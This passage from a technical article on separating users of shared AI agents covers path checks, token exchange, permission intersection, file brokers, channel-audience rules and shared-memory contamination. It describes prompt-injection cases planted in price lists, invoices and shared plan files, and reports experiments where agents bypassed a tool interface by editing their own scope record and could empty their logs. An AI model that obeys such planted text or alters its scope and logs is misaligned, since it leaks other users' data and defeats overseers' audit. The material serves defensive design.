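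| `read_file` on `/srv/agent/ben/../ana/march.txt` | refused, if the check works out where the path leads |
| `read_file` on `/srv/agent/ben/link.txt`, a link to Ana's file | refused, if the check follows links |
| shell tool with `cat /srv/agent/ana/march.txt` | the file opens |
| shell tool with a Python script that opens Ana's file | the file opens |

The two dots in the third path mean "one folder up", so the path leads to Ana's file although it begins with the name of Ben's folder. A check that compares only the beginning of the path would allow it. The link could come from an archive that Ben asked the agent to unpack. Claude Code handles links by checking both the path the model requested and the file it leads to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads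 to the approved location, in case somebody swapped the link after the check.

With that care, the check can control `read_file` well, because the tool does one thing and the model can choose only the path. The check has no effect on the last two calls, which reach the file through the shell tool. The kernel allows them because the process runs as `agent`.

A framework can try to extend its rules to shell commands. Claude Code's rules for reading files also apply to commands it recognises, such as `cat`, so they would block the fifth call if the operator had denied access to Ana's folder. But they don't cover a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file, or a script that opens files itself. For those cases, Anthropic recommends a sandbox that the operating system enforces. In LangChain's Deep Agents library, path rules apply only to the built-in file tools, not to tools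 that a developer adds or environments in which the agent can run arbitrary commands. If no rule matches, the library allows the operation. LangChain also says its local shell is inappropriate for multi-tenant systems, because commands there run with the permissions of the host's user.

Restricting only the shell also leaves a gap. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the built-in file tools run outside it and follow the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox limits everything Claude reads. An operator who sandboxed Ben's shell commands but forgot the check on `read_file` would still leave Ana's invoices exposed.

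### Complete mediation

The path check lacks complete mediation, the principle that every access to a protected resource must pass a check. Mellafe Zuvic takes this principle from a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder. For a shared agent, it means that no sequence of tool calls Ben can cause may reach Ana's data without a check of his rights, and that he must not be able to change or switch off the check.

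Pirch and colleagues explain why separating users is easier in an operating system than in an agent framework. On Unix-like systems, almost any attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, where the kernel can check it. An agent may read the same file with `cat`, `grep`, `sed` or a tool that came with a skill, and not all of these reads pass through the framework in a form it can check. The framework does have a record of whether Ana or Ben made the request, which the kernel lacks.

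A single unprotected route can defeat isolation, even in a framework without a shell. Ji and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT, a research system that runs each tool in its own compartment and flags any tool call outside an approved plan. The system didn't properly check the permissions of the anonymous compartments it used for intermediate steps. The researchers hid instructions in documents that the agent retrieved. Attacks through the anonymous compartments succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 43% to 55% when the instructions reached the central planning component, which had no such isolation.

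For the server in the example, the operator would have to list every way to reach Ana's invoices, including `read_file` and the tools that search, edit and attach files or look up old sessions and memories. A newly installed skill may add another, so the operator has to review the list whenever the tools change.

### The argument for isolation in the framework

People who favour the framework as the boundary can point to its knowledge of the user, its finer rules and its lower cost.

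The first point is correct for the agent that Ana and Ben share now. But the advantage disappears once each person has a separate process or container, because the account or container then identifies the person. The sender ID also identifies only who wrote the message, so if the model follows the instruction in Ben's price list while working for Ana, the framework still treats the resulting calls as Ana's.

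A stronger reason to separate users inside the framework is that it can enforce finer rules than file permissions can express. For example, it can let Ben see the total of Ana's invoices but not the bank details, cap his refunds at €50, and allow emails only to colleagues. These rules work well when they depend on something exact, such as an amount or an address, but are unreliable when they depend on what the user intended.

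Another of Ji and colleagues' smart-home tests illustrates the difficulty. The owner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL, the defence under test, correctly made the agent read the message first and then grant access. But an attacker had added his own ID to the message, and the agent gave him access instead. A policy that blocked every door command after an unchecked message would have stopped him, but it would also have locked out the daughter. A list of approved IDs would solve the problem if the owner had already put her daughter on it, but somebody has to write such lists and keep them up to date. The agent could also ask the user each time, though Pirch and colleagues warn that people get tired of such questions and approve too much.

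One framework process can serve twenty people, and a check in ordinary code takes very little time. SEAgent's checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, although that test used no labels or active policies. Its memory added more overhead in short conversations, because a second model has to choose the entries. In one benchmark, tasks with a single tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. In longer tasks with several agents, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) fell by about a third or more, and the running time changed little.

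Labeling tools also takes people's time. Ji and colleagues compared a model's labels for 80 tools with human annotators' labels. The two sets mostly matched, but agreement was weakest on how sensitive a tool was, and one rating that is too low can let a harmful call through. For example, the model gave a low rating to a tool that opens web addresses, while the humans rated it higher because it could lead to phishing.

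As with OpenClaw's team roles, a fault in the shared code can expose everyone at once. If Ben had his own agent, a mistake in it wouldn't by itself expose anyone else.

The shell remains the most serious objection to framework isolation, but defenders can reasonably reply that the operator can remove it. Pirch and colleagues recommend that agents write files, use the network and handle credentials through narrow interfaces instead of unrestricted commands. Some products can already limit their tools. OpenClaw, for example, leaves out its tools for editing, writing and patching files in a read-only session and refuses calls to the exec tool. This covers only the tools OpenClaw manages itself, since another vendor's agent program running inside it may keep its own. It also doesn't stop users from reading each other's files, so the operator would still need a path check to keep Ben out of Ana's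 folder.

Ana's request to add up her invoices doesn't require a shell. Tools for listing files, reading them and adding numbers would be enough, and the framework could check each one. The same is true of many assistants that answer questions about leave, look up bookings or file expenses.

But the operator has to be strict about what counts as narrow. Tools that run Python don't qualify, nor does any list of approved programs that includes `find`, which can start other programs. Even `git` can run code that somebody has left in a project folder, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks for confirmation before a command that changes to another folder and runs `git` there.

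Removing the shell also makes the agent less useful. If a supplier sends Ana a spreadsheet in a strange format, the agent can no longer write a short script to read it. A team of programmers would lose more, since their agent couldn't build the software or run its tests. If they keep the shell, they still need an operating-system boundary around each person's commands.

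## Tying each action to the rights of the user who asked

Suppose Ana and Ben now have separate agents in separate containers, and the company has moved its invoices to an online accounting service. Ana may open the supplier accounts there, while Ben may open only the price lists. To save time, the operator set up a single service account (a login for software rather than a person) and put its key in both containers.

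Ben asks his agent for the supplier accounts. His container has none of Ana's files, but the agent doesn't need them. It sends a request with the shared key, and the accounting service checks what the service account may open and returns the data. Moving each agent to its own virtual machine wouldn't help, because the key works equally well from there. The operator could cut Ben's container off from the service, but Ben would then lose the price lists too.

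Surapani and colleagues argue that security depends on whose authority an action uses, not on whether the agent holds a credential. The accounting service can check this only if each request identifies Ben in a form his agent can't alter.

### A shared key, the user's own login or a token for both

The operator could give Ben's agent his own login, either by storing his password or by letting the agent control a browser in which he has signed in. The service then applies Ben's rights and refuses to open the supplier accounts. But the agent can now do everything Ben can do on the service, including things he never wanted an agent to do, and the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from his. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes such impersonation as common and a cause of gaps in accountability.

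The third arrangement is an access token that names both Ben and the agent. An access token is data that a program sends with a request instead of a password.

| | Shared key | Ben's own login | Token naming Ben and the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights that apply | the service account's | Ben's | those that Ben and the agent both have |
| Supplier accounts, at Ben's request | open | refused | refused |
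| Other things Ben can do on the service | depends on the service account | all available to the agent | only those the operator allowed the agent |
| Name in the service's log | the service account | Ben | Ben and the agent |

A shared key is still reasonable for data that everyone may see, such as a list of public holidays. The AWS guide *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends one for organisation-wide data. It also describes a consent login, in which the user approves the agent's access on a web page. This avoids sharing a password, but AWS considers it impractical for background work because the user must be present.

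### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension for trading one token for another. If Ana asks for her unpaid invoices, it could work like this:

1. Ana signs in to the company's identity system and receives a signed token. Its `sub` field (for "subject") names her, and an optional `may_act` field names the agent as a program that may act for her.
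2. The framework receives this token with her message. It also has a token that identifies the agent.
3. The framework sends both to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. Ana's is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token. The request also gives the target, here the accounting service, and the scope, here permission to read invoices.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy. It can use `may_act` to check that this agent may act for Ana.
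5. It issues a new token. The `sub` field still names Ana, and an `act` field names the agent. The token is valid only for the accounting service, only for reading invoices and only for a short time, perhaps a minute.
6. The framework sends the new token with its request. The accounting service checks the signature, the target and the expiry time, then applies Ana's rights within the token's scope.

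The signature keeps Ben from changing `ben` to `ana` in his own token. Any change to the contents invalidates the signature, and only the authorization server has the key to make a new one.

Jones and colleagues call the exchange delegation when the resulting token names both Ana and the agent. The actor token is optional, but without it the exchange produces impersonation, in which the service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Ana.

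The standard leaves several security decisions to the operator. A request that lists two permissions and two services covers every combination of them, so requesting a token for one service at a time is safer. The operator should also require the framework to authenticate itself to the authorization server, because otherwise anyone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for others. Cancelling the original token does not necessarily cancel a token obtained in exchange for it. If an administrator cancels Ana's original token at ten o'clock, a one-hour token issued just before may keep working until almost eleven, unless the accounting service checks her current rights on every call.

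Scheduled jobs are harder. If Ana wants a report every night at three, she won't be signed in to start the exchange. The standard allows refresh tokens for such cases, but these are the long-lived credentials that NVIDIA's testers collected from agents.

Products also differ in how they record the agent's name. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal for another standard, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the acting program across token types. An operator who connects several services therefore has to check that each one reads the `act` field.

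### The intersection rule

A token that names two parties raises the question of whose permissions count. In Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, the answer is the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Suppose the operator allows the agent to do A, B and C, and it is acting for Ben, who may do B and D.

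| Permission | Agent | Ben | Agent acting for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read supplier accounts | yes | no | no |
| B: read price lists | yes | yes | yes |
| C: send payment reminders | yes | no | no |
| D: approve expenses | no | yes | no |

When the agent acts for a user, it may do only what both it and the user are permitted to do. Suppose the agent has three permissions, one of which is reading price lists, and Ben has two, reading price lists and approving expense claims. When working for Ben, the agent may only read price lists. Ben can't use it to exercise the two permissions he lacks. The rule also protects Ben from the agent. If a malicious document gets the model to try to approve an expense claim, the call fails because the agent lacks that permission, even though Ben could have approved the claim himself.

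The overlap also has to apply to individual records. In Microsoft's example, an administrator allows an application to update every user's profile. That approval doesn't let each person who runs the application update everyone else's profile, because it applies to the application and not the person. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* states the general limit that the application can never have more privileges than the signed-in user.

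This limit applies only to what Microsoft calls delegated permissions. An administrator can instead grant application permissions, which give the program direct access to all the data they cover, whoever is using it, as the shared key did in Ana and Ben's case.

The agent's own duties, such as keeping a log, still need an exception to the intersection rule. A separate program with its own narrow credential can do these jobs, as long as the model can't choose what that program opens.

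### A broker for files on the server

A small trusted program can control access to local files in a similar way to OAuth tokens, which the kernel doesn't read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and carries out approved requests. One of these systems, ZTAC, identifies the object a request leads to before deciding whether to allow it, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

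On Ana and Ben's server, the operator could build such an intermediary, or broker, from ordinary parts of Linux. The broker runs under its own account, the only one that may open the users' folders. The tools run under an account that can't open any of them. When Ben asks for his price list:

1. The gateway verifies Ben's user ID and asks the broker for a private connection, which the broker records as Ben's.
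2. The framework starts the tool in a new process and gives it this connection. A sandbox keeps the process away from all others.
3. The tool sends the path `prices.txt` over the connection and asks to read the file. The request has no field for a user's name.
4. The broker looks for the path inside Ben's folder. It refuses if a link or a pair of dots leads out of the folder.
5. The broker opens the file for reading and passes the open handle, a file descriptor, back over the connection.
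6. The tool reads the file through the handle.

This works because Linux checks the permission bits when a program opens a file, not each time it reads from it. The handle is close to a capability, so the tool can read this one file even though its own account can't open it. If the model instead runs `cat /srv/agent/ana/march.txt` in a shell, the command fails because it runs under the tools' account. So the broker is compatible with a shell, unlike the path check inside the framework.

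The framework must start a new process for each request, so that no tool holds handles to both users' files. Handles stay valid after a user loses access, so the framework must also end the process when access is lost. File contents still go back to the shared framework, which must keep each user's contents out of the other's prompts.

A broker suits agents that handle a few documents at a time. For a task that opens thousands of files, such as building software, mounting Ben's folder in a container is simpler.

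### The Stochastic Deputy experiment

The broker's request has no field for a user's name because the model might fill in the wrong one. In September 2026, Baig and colleagues reported an experiment on tools that have such a field.

Their agents answered questions about hotel bookings. The user had the right to see three hotels and was working on one of them. The researchers compared three versions, or arms:

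- In the first, the model named a hotel in each call, and the server checked that the user had a right to it.
- In the second, the tool had no argument for the hotel. The server took it from a record of the session's scope.
- The third was like the first, but with a standing instruction never to fetch data from another hotel.

The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. Some trials contained only the ordinary task. In others, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, the message contained a fake system order, or a guest's note in the bookings contained an instruction. The researchers judged each trial by the server's log, not the agent's own report.

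| Version | Trials with a plausible request | Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked by the server | 41 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 0 |
| Hotel argument plus instruction | 33 | 0 |

In the first version, the model tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26 attempts. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which never tried. The fake orders and guests' notes led to leaks in another 46 of 132 trials of this version.

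Without the argument, no request for another hotel passed through the tool's interface. But in 12 of the 56 trials, the agent got around the interface because it could write to its own scope record.

A deployment therefore has to keep the scope somewhere the agent can't change it. Baig and colleagues do this with a signed token in the hotel system their own organisation runs. They sent its server seven kinds of request with missing, altered or invalid credentials, and it refused them all. They didn't test whether the server accepts a newly created valid token.

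In the experiment behind the 26 out of 26 figure, the user had a right to all three hotels, so the server's check worked as its programmers intended. It would still have refused a hotel outside the user's rights. A check like this would also have stopped a call from Ben's agent that named Ana's folder. The experiment shows that checking a user's rights leaves the choice among permitted resources to the model.

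The instruction in the third version seems to have worked as well as removing the argument, but the evidence for it is thinner. The researchers tested that version only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, and the GPT-5.6 models had declined even without the instruction, so only Claude's results show whether it helps. Claude tried to read the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of 18 with it. The researchers didn't test the instruction on Gemini or the older GPT model, which had been the most susceptible to fake orders.

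### The same agent with and without a shell

All 12 agents that got around the interface had a shell, and none of the models without a shell did so. Baig and colleagues first thought the shell was the cause. To test this, they ran Claude on the version without the hotel argument, 15 times with only the hotel tools and 15 times with a shell and file access as well, keeping everything else the same. No data leaked in any of the 30 trials.

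This shows that a shell doesn't lead every model to bypass the interface, but not that a shell is safe. The 12 bypasses came from Gemini and the older GPT model, which the researchers didn't test in pairs. Claude had not bypassed the interface in their other trials either. The groups are also small. If an agent with a shell bypassed the interface 10% of the time, 15 trials would produce no bypass about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

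An agent without write access to its scope record can't alter that record, regardless of how its model behaves. The operator controls this access but has much less control over how the next version of the model will behave.

### Applying the user's rights in the database

Once the user's identity reaches the server, something still has to add it to every database query. If each tool adds its own filter, a programmer will eventually forget one, and that query will return everyone's data without an error message.

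Baig and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The database can apply the filter itself and return an error if a program tries to bypass it, or all queries can pass through one module that adds the filter. The second option requires no change to the database, but the program's database account can still read every row, so any code that bypasses the module can too. Their production system used this weaker option when they measured it.

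A filter on one table also doesn't protect the tables linked to it. A query for the Harbour's bookings may look up each guest in a register that several hotels share. In one case, 15.72% of the links led to a different hotel's record, and the records the researchers inspected contained names and telephone numbers. The filter has to apply to every table in the query.

Reused database connections are a less obvious risk. Programs often keep connections open to save time. If Ana's scope is still attached to a connection when Ben's request uses it, he gets her data even though the query is correct. Baig and colleagues open a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds over their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Resetting the scope before each reuse would be faster, but a faulty reset would cause the same leak.

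### Amazon's design

Amazon offers much of this as a service. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* announced that developers could exchange a user's token for a narrower token that names both the user and the agent and is valid for one target. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* reported in August on a fuller design, in which sales and finance staff share one agent but are allowed to see different customer records.

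Employees sign in and receive signed tokens that state their department. AgentCore, the service that runs the agent, checks the access token before any of the agent's code starts and rejects anyone outside sales and finance. The two departments are separated from each other only later, at the three places where the company keeps its data, and AWS handles each place differently.

The agent has no access of its own to the records in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. It sends the user's signed identity token to another Amazon service, which copies the department from the token into temporary credentials that last 15 minutes in the example. The database's access policy compares the department in the credentials with the one at the start of each record's key. If a salesperson's agent tries to read finance records, the request fails, regardless of why the model made it.

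For internal documents, the agent uses its own role, and its code adds a filter for the user's department. AWS acknowledges that only the application enforces this filter, because the access policy can't check it. A misled model can't remove the filter if ordinary code always adds it, but a bug or a shell command that uses the agent's role could bypass it. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends a separate document collection for each department.

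Salesforce, an online service for managing customer relationships, receives a token through the exchange. Salesforce uses the token to identify the employee and applies its own sharing rules, so the agent's query needs no filter. The password that AgentCore uses for the exchange stays outside the agent.

AWS claims that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". For DynamoDB and Salesforce, this is convincing insofar as it concerns the model's choices. AWS itself says the document filter is weaker. The database example also separates users only by department, so if Ana and Ben both worked in finance, each could read the other's records. An operator could use a personal identifier instead, since the method works with any attribute in the token.

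The design also still needs a boundary around each user's agent, because the agent's code holds that user's identity token while it works. If Ana's and Ben's requests ran in one process with a shell, Ben might be able to find Ana's token and use it to obtain her credentials.

The Salesforce example also doesn't match the announcement, because it sets the actor token to "None". According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange with only a subject token can't express delegation, so Salesforce may receive only the employee's identity. AgentCore links the user and the agent in an internal token, so the operator would have to check AgentCore's records to find the agent's role.

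### Logs that name the user and the agent

Suppose someone discovers that a supplier's bank details have changed. If the agents share a key, the accounting service's log records only the service account, and anyone who uses an agent could be responsible. If the agent used Ana's login, the log records Ana as the user. She says she didn't do it, but nobody can tell from the log whether she changed the details by hand or her agent did.

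A log entry that names both the agent and Ana shows that the agent made the change while acting for her. The operator then knows to look at the agent's conversation with her, where the cause may turn out to be an instruction in Ben's price list. The entry should therefore also identify the message or task behind the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three from start to finish.

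If one agent passes work to another, a token can list the whole chain by nesting `act` fields. The service may base its access decision only on the user and the current agent, and the earlier agents are listed only as a history.

Baig and colleagues point out that a log based on credentials attributes each action to whoever the credential names, even if someone else used it. Their own log at first attributed a leak to the wrong agent, and they had to compare times to correct it. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk. So does a second log in the gateway that records who sent each message, since the two logs should agree.

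The log also has to contain enough detail. Baig and colleagues' production log lists the tables a query touched but not the filters it applied. If Clara's agent reads the Park's bookings while she is working on the Harbour, the entry looks the same as if it had read the Harbour's. The agent must also be unable to change the log. Most agents in the tests by Pirch and colleagues could empty theirs.

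### Misuse of access that the user does have

The malicious invoice containing instructions for Ana's agent to email her folder to an outsider can pass every check described so far. If Ana and the agent are both allowed to read invoices and send email, the intersection of their permissions includes both actions. The token correctly identifies Ana and the agent, and the log accurately records the theft but doesn't stop it.

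The operator can narrow the token further. Adding up invoices requires only permission to read them, so a token for that task needn't include email. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. They recommend a separate decision each time data crosses to another service or person.

In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a language model chooses the permissions for each task from the task's description, and it may choose too many. Signed tokens can prevent later agents from adding permissions, but they can't correct the original selection. Fixed sets of permissions for common tasks are more predictable but less flexible. Another system, SUDP, ties the user's approval to an exact description of one operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. If Ana approved an email with the total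 to her manager, the agent couldn't use her approval to send the folder to someone else.

Clara's token should also be narrower. If it covers only the Harbour, the request for the Park's bookings fails. Baig and colleagues' design lets the agent switch hotels through a separate tool, which checks the choice against the user's rights. But the model still chooses the hotel, so it would be safer for Clara to choose it herself in a menu that the agent can't operate.

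User-bound rights also have to be set correctly. If an administrator gave Ben access to the supplier accounts by mistake, the service will open them for his agent. Ben might never have noticed the mistake, but an agent that searches everything he can open could find the accounts within minutes.

These rights also cannot stop Ben from deliberately misusing what he is allowed to see. He can ask his agent to copy all the price lists, then send them to a competitor from his own phone. A limit on volume might catch this, much as ScopeGate's ceiling stops large payments, but Ben could stay below it by copying the lists gradually. The company would have the same problem without an agent, because Ben could copy the lists by hand, though more slowly.

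## Files, conversations and memory that users mean to share

Ana and Ben are also working together on an offer to furnish a school. They want to edit the same drafts, discuss them with an agent in a chat channel, have it remember what they agree on and get a progress report every Monday. Strict separation would prevent all of this, so the operator has to allow some sharing. But a shared folder, channel or memory often exposes more than its users intended.

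### A project folder for two agents

Suppose the two agents run under the accounts `agent-ana` and `agent-ben`, and each person's private folder keeps mode 700. The operator creates a group named `offer`, adds both accounts to it, and assigns a new folder, `/srv/shared/offer`, to that group. Mode 770 gives the folder's owner and the group full access and everyone else none.

Group access to a shared folder isn't quite enough, because a file that Ben's agent creates there normally gets the main group of that agent's account, and the file's group permissions may then not apply to Ana's agent. If the operator sets the folder's mode to 2770, new files take the folder's group instead. Permission to delete a file depends on the folder, not the file, so either agent can delete the other's drafts, even those it can't edit. Mode 3770 limits deletion to the file's owner, the folder's owner and root.

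If each agent has its own container, the operator can mount the common folder in both as `/project`, next to each person's private folder at `/data`. The kernel still compares numeric group IDs, so the group normally needs the same ID in both containers.

A symbolic link in a shared folder can expose another user's private files. Suppose Ben creates a link in the project folder that points to `/data/march.txt`. That path doesn't exist in his container, but in Ana's it holds her March invoices. If she asks her agent to merge everything in the project folder into one document there, the agent follows the link and copies her invoices to where Ben can read them. This can happen without an injected instruction or an obvious mistake by the model. A merging tool that did not follow links out of the project folder would prevent the leak.

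### Ben's file in Ana's session

Text in a shared file can have the same effect, like the instruction in Ben's price list:

1. Ben adds a line to `/project/plan.md` that asks everyone to save their source documents in `/project/sources`.
2. On Thursday, Ana asks her agent to update the offer with the costs in her invoices. The agent reads the plan and the invoices.
3. The model follows Ben's line and copies the invoices to `/project/sources`.
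4. Ben opens them there.

Every step complies with the file permissions, and Ben may not have meant any harm. He might have been thinking of product brochures.

Ben could have written the line weeks earlier. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that an agent may read such text much later, in another session or a scheduled task, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss the connection. It argues for labels that stay with the file. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) demonstrated a delayed effect between apps that share one user's chat. A malicious app added an instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches, and when the user later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT passed the wrong city to another, harmless app. They blame a shared context that doesn't record where each piece of text came from.

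The instruction can also spread to other people's assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant keeps the instruction in memory and reproduces it in a new document, which another person's assistant then reads.

Mounting the project folder read-only for Ana would stop her agent from copying the invoices there, but she could no longer edit the offer. It is better to do project work in a separate session whose container has `/project` but not `/data`, and whose credentials give access only to the project's data. Ben's line can then expose little that he couldn't already read. When the offer needs a figure from an invoice, Ana has to copy it over herself, which is inconvenient but makes her decide what to share.

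### Everyone who reads the reply

People in a channel also read the answers to other people's questions. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer gives an agent their own credentials and adds it to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent's reply reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

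Checking the analyst's rights would have stopped this request. But if the officer had asked the same question, that check would have passed and the analyst would still have read the answer. Kolhe therefore proposes that the agent use only data that every member of the audience may see. Suppose the channel for the school offer has three members, Ana, Ben and Tom, a freelance designer:

data for the channel = Ana's data ∩ Ben's data ∩ Tom's data

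| Data | Ana | Ben | Tom | Allowed in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Price list | yes | yes | no | no |
| Supplier accounts | yes | no | no | no |
| Tom's daily rate | yes | no | yes | no |

The agent's own permissions can further limit what it shares. The agent could tell Tom his rate in a private conversation, but not in the channel, because Ben would read it too.

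The rule has to cover the data used to produce a reply as well as the words in it. Suppose a desk has a list price of €100, and staff know that the company keeps at least 20% of the selling price as margin. Ana asks in the channel for the largest possible discount. The agent looks up what the supplier charges and answers "12%". Ben can now work out that the supplier charges €70.40, which is 80% of the €88 selling price. A filter that searched the reply for the supplier's price would have found nothing. Kolhe wants the system to apply the rule before it retrieves any data, which would have kept the supplier's price from the agent.

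He works for Okta, which sells identity and authorization products, and his evidence is weaker than his argument. In the four security flaws he cites, attackers impersonated a user or had data sent to an address they controlled. These cases are a reason to check where data goes, but they don't show how often colleagues learn things they shouldn't from a channel.

### How well models judge an audience

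*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the operator leaves this judgement to the model, using 562 generated workplace group chats. In each, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes on that person, including a private fact such as a health condition. The chat ends with a colleague's question that the assistant could answer usefully without revealing that fact.

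To compare group chats with private ones, the researchers told the assistant who should not learn the secret. GPT-5.5 still revealed it in 14% of one-to-one chats and 27% of group chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% and 23%. Six of the seven models revealed it more often in group chats.

The assistant usually has no such note. Without one, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of the group chats and gave a useful answer in 82%. The strictest privacy instruction reduced leaks to 9% but also reduced useful answers to 66%. The chats were synthetic and other models judged the answers, so these figures are better for comparing settings than for predicting leaks in a real office.

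Part of the cause may be that most models learn from conversations with a single user. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same assumption in chat interfaces, which usually have only one role for "the user". When several people write, the software puts all their messages into that role and adds their names as ordinary text. Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models separately who was in the chat and who should know the secret. Smaller models often got this wrong, but stronger ones sometimes answered correctly and leaked the secret anyway, so confusion about who is present doesn't explain every leak.

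Newer models have the same problem. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) gave one agent all of a team's information and asked it to gather only what a decision required. Of the details it should have left out, GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, passed on 19% in at least one of three runs, despite a strong privacy instruction. Kimi K2.5, the worst, passed on about half.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, personal details unrelated to the task almost never leaked, but 36% of those attached to a useful fact did. The agent may need to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, for example, but not that she has a medical appointment. An operator can store her availability and the reason as separate records with different permissions, so that the agent doesn't have to separate them. This works for calendars, but someone has to know in advance which details to separate.

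### What the audience rule costs

While Tom is in the channel, the agent can discuss only the delivery dates in the table. In a channel of two hundred people, everyone is limited to what the member with the fewest rights can see. People would soon stop asking the agent questions there, or would give Tom access to the price list to make the agent useful again.

One remedy is for the agent to post the delivery dates in the channel and send Ana the permitted discount in a private message. *Harness-MU* (2026) similarly prepares separate guidance for each user. The software supplies the access decisions, and a model plans how to decline politely and offer other help. The model's instructions forbid it to mention who else has access, because even a refusal can reveal information. Private replies fit the audience rule well, provided the framework retrieves the data for each reply separately and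 doesn't rely on a model to remove what Tom may not see.

Ana may also decide that her colleagues should know the discount. The agent can then give her a private draft to post herself. This leaves the decision to disclose it with someone who has the authority to make it, which a fixed rule can't do.

The membership list also changes. Suppose only Ana and Ben are in the channel on Monday, so the agent may quote the price list. On Thursday they invite Tom. In many chat services he can scroll up and read Monday's reply, even though it followed the rule when the agent posted it. The price list is also still in the channel's session, so the agent could repeat it when answering Tom.

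The framework can start a new session whenever someone joins, or leave out earlier text that the new member isn't allowed to see, but it can't control what Tom reads in the chat history. An operator could count everyone who might later join as part of the audience, but that would leave very little to discuss in a channel open to all staff. Posting a link to sensitive data instead of the data itself is usually more practical. The service that stores the price list then checks each reader's rights when they open it, so Tom is refused on Thursday and Ben loses access if his rights change. Links don't help if Ben copies the prices into the channel himself.

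### Ben's conventions in Ana's answers

A shared memory is useful because the agent can apply what it learned from one person to another person's work. But the agent can also misapply what it learned, even when no one is attacking it. Suppose Ben tells the agent that "last year" in his reports means the past twelve months. The agent remembers this, and when Ana asks for last year's sales, meaning the calendar year, it gives her the wrong total with no sign of the error.

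Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied such accidents in a controlled experiment. They wrote 34 conventions that were harmless where they first came up and belonged to three types:

- The convention changes what a word means, as with "last year".
- It changes how the agent processes a result, for example by rounding costs to whole dollars.
- It changes the procedure, for example by counting each patient once instead of counting every treatment.

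The study tested two kinds of shared state, both with GPT-4o. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, drawing on similar past questions and their solutions from a shared memory. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace where it could see everyone's earlier conversations.

For each convention, the researchers chose up to three later tasks that the agent had solved correctly without it. They then reran each task three times with the earlier user's exchange in the shared state. They counted a run as contaminated if the exchange changed the result.

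As a remedy, a model rewrote each exchange before the agent stored it, keeping the general task and removing personal conventions. If the model couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing.

| Shared state | Contaminated runs | With the rewriting step |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III dataset | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU dataset | 71% | 33% |
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |

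Rewriting worked much better on conversations than on the hospital agent's memory because a convention in a conversation exists only as text, while the memory also kept it in stored code. For example, one user asked only for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Rewriting removed the request but left the code, so a later user who wanted the difference between the first and last readings got 26 instead of −1.

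The percentages don't show how often this happens in practice. Yang and colleagues made the later questions similar to the earlier ones, and the hospital agent retrieved four of only five stored entries, so it was very likely to find the convention. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It does show that ordinary requests are enough to cause the problem, and that cleaning the text isn't enough when the agent reuses code. The errors can also be hard to notice. On eICU, nearly all the contaminated runs that failed gave a wrong answer rather than no answer.

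### Recording whose memory it is

The agent would have less reason to apply Ben's definition to Ana if the memory recorded that the definition was Ben's. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this idea with login details, which are more dangerous than a definition. Agents in a simulated world of 99 users had a memory containing login details from earlier tasks.

When the researchers pooled everyone's logins, the memory search returned another user's login for 85% of the apps a task required, but the agents rarely used those logins. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with somebody else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models then used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs.

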